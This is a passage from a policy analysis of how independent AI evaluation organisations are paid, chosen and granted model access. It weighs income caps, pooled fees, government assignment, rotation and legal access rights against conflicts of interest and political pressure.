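With a cap of at least 20 percent but below 50 percent, all five developers would have to use the same IVO. No IVO could comply with a cap below 20 percent, because even one that all five shared would get a fifth of its income from each, a larger share than Washington Mutual's. A single IVO would have the advantage that developers could not leave it for one they preferred. But it would be much like a government agency, without the competition that is supposed to justify using private examiners.

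More IVOs could survive if they divided the work by kind of risk. ARI would accredit them separately for each of five kinds, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Five specialist IVOs could then each examine all five developers and get 20 percent of their income from each developer.

IVOs could also find other customers. Kalkar and colleagues want them to examine companies that use AI as well as those that build it. A large consultancy could stay under almost any cap on income from one developer, and Anthropic has already partnered with one, Accenture, to set up an evaluation practice. But a consultancy might build its other services on the same developer's models, and the cap wouldn't measure that kind of dependence.

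The effect of a cap also depends on who picks the examiner and how the money reaches it.

| Arrangement | What could a developer do about a strict examiner? |
|---|---|
| Developer picks the IVO and pays it | Hire another one, or offer more money to a friendlier one |
| Developer picks the IVO, and a pool pays a fixed price | Hire another one, which would then get the money |
| Government assigns the IVO, and the developer pays it | Dispute the bill or pay late |
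| Government assigns the IVO, and a pool pays it | Lobby the government for another IVO or a smaller pool |

The biggest improvement comes from taking the choice of examiner away from the developer, which was also part of the reform that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest. Pooling fees without this change mainly stops developers from competing on price for a friendly examiner.

ARI would combine the two methods of selection. The government would first examine every developer itself. If enough good IVOs emerged, each developer would pick one for each kind of risk to work alongside the government's examiners. In the final stage, the government would assign a second IVO and do fewer examinations itself. All fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs. A marked difference between two examiners' findings would prompt a review, so a lenient IVO would risk being exposed.

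ARI would also rotate examiners. Rotation gives examiners less reason to please a client, since the client will leave anyway. But with only two or three IVOs in a field, each would soon get the same client back.

Supporters of developer choice can reply that an IVO's report is worth buying only if people trust it. An IVO would have so few clients that one scandal could ruin its business, and under the FRONTIER Act it could also lose its licence. Credit rating agencies needed public trust too, yet they gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Reputation may be an even weaker check on AI evaluators, because catastrophes are rare and an IVO could approve inadequate safeguards for years before anything went wrong.

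### How private evaluators are paid now

Some evaluators refuse developers' money. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI agents, has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals. Britain's AI Security Institute also supports it, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

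Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo turns down work if payment depends on the result, refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules prevent the most obvious rewards for leniency, but a dissatisfied client could still decline to hire Apollo again.

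METR's approach gives developers less financial influence, but it is hard to expand. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, writes that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff, because judging the companies' safety arguments requires people who know the latest research. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropy as unpredictable and insufficient for this work, and proposes a common AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring its founding members together and provide the initial money, so developers would probably have a large say in the fund's original rules.

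Kalkar and colleagues describe how states have begun to set their own requirements. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets an organisation earn official status as an IVO by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require developers to hire one. Illinois has done more to create demand by requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Connecticut is starting a pilot in which up to five IVOs can assess AI systems against the state's standards.

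### What developers can withhold besides money

METR takes no money from developers, but it still needs their cooperation. It uses many free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge for, and relies on companies for access to some systems. Nguyen and colleagues write that each company grants access at its own discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

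A tester funded entirely by taxpayers can have the same problem. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so a company that disliked its findings could stop sharing models with it before release.

Developers have offered more access under political pressure. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, and that tensions over publishing the findings soon followed. Evaluators inside a company may see much more, but that helps the public little if the company can stop them from reporting it.

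A legal right of access would be stronger. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to report any material limit on what it could see, and a developer that wrongly withheld access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. For Anthropic, the maximum penalty would be about half a percent of its average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A court could also order the developer to comply, which would probably worry the developer more than the penalty. But the right would cover only licensed IVOs and the auditors that developers hire, so a university team would still depend on goodwill.

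Nguyen and colleagues propose an agreement in which each developer would commit funding for several years along with access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. This would protect an evaluator during the agreement, but the developer could threaten not to renew it. A permanent legal duty would avoid that problem.

The danger is greatest while participation is voluntary. In the early stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer could withhold its models and its money while the standards body was writing its first tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start. A developer's refusal to cooperate would threaten such an agency far less, because the developer would need its permission to release a model.

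Evaluators also depend on developers for staff. Khan thinks a good evaluator has to hire people from frontier companies, and that some movement back is almost unavoidable. OpenAI proposes faster hiring and temporary periods of government service, but no accompanying rules on conflicts of interest. The study of bank examiners found no sign that they were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank, which is mildly reassuring. But AI companies' pay may be more tempting than banks', and fees could help by letting an evaluator pay its own staff more.

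### When too little money is the greater danger

Hassabis argues that a standards body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract excellent staff and pay for large-scale tests. An underfunded evaluator might have to rely on developers' own results, accept free computing from them or leave some models untested. The patent office and state bank supervisors seem to have been more lenient when they were short of money.

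Suppose a tax-funded evaluator can examine only two of ten new models but reports every serious problem it finds, while a fee-funded evaluator can examine all ten. If serious problems are spread evenly among the models, the fee-funded evaluator would have to overlook or hide more than 80 percent of the problems to report fewer than the tax-funded one. A good tax-funded evaluator would narrow the gap by choosing the riskiest models. This calculation also leaves out the harm that false reassurance could do, since officials might stop looking for problems in a model that had passed.

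Industry funding could also make evaluation results less useful abroad. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards.

Public funding also exposes evaluators to political pressure, as the removal of CAISI's director suggests. A developer could lobby the president's advisers for a lenient evaluation, and an administration hostile to a developer could demand a harsh one.

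Khan nevertheless thinks Congress should seriously consider having the government do the assessments itself. Private assessors are useful when an agency has too much work to handle, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. Government examiners would not depend on winning a developer's business, and they could work more easily with classified information. ARI agrees that the government should start by doing all the examinations, but expects the work to outgrow the government's capacity.

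Using both public and private examiners helps only if the same people can't put pressure on both. ARI would limit the government's power over developers by having emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. But the government alone would accredit the private examiners, and it would run the fund that paid them and assign some of their work. An administration that wanted a particular result could threaten the examiners' business as effectively as a developer could.
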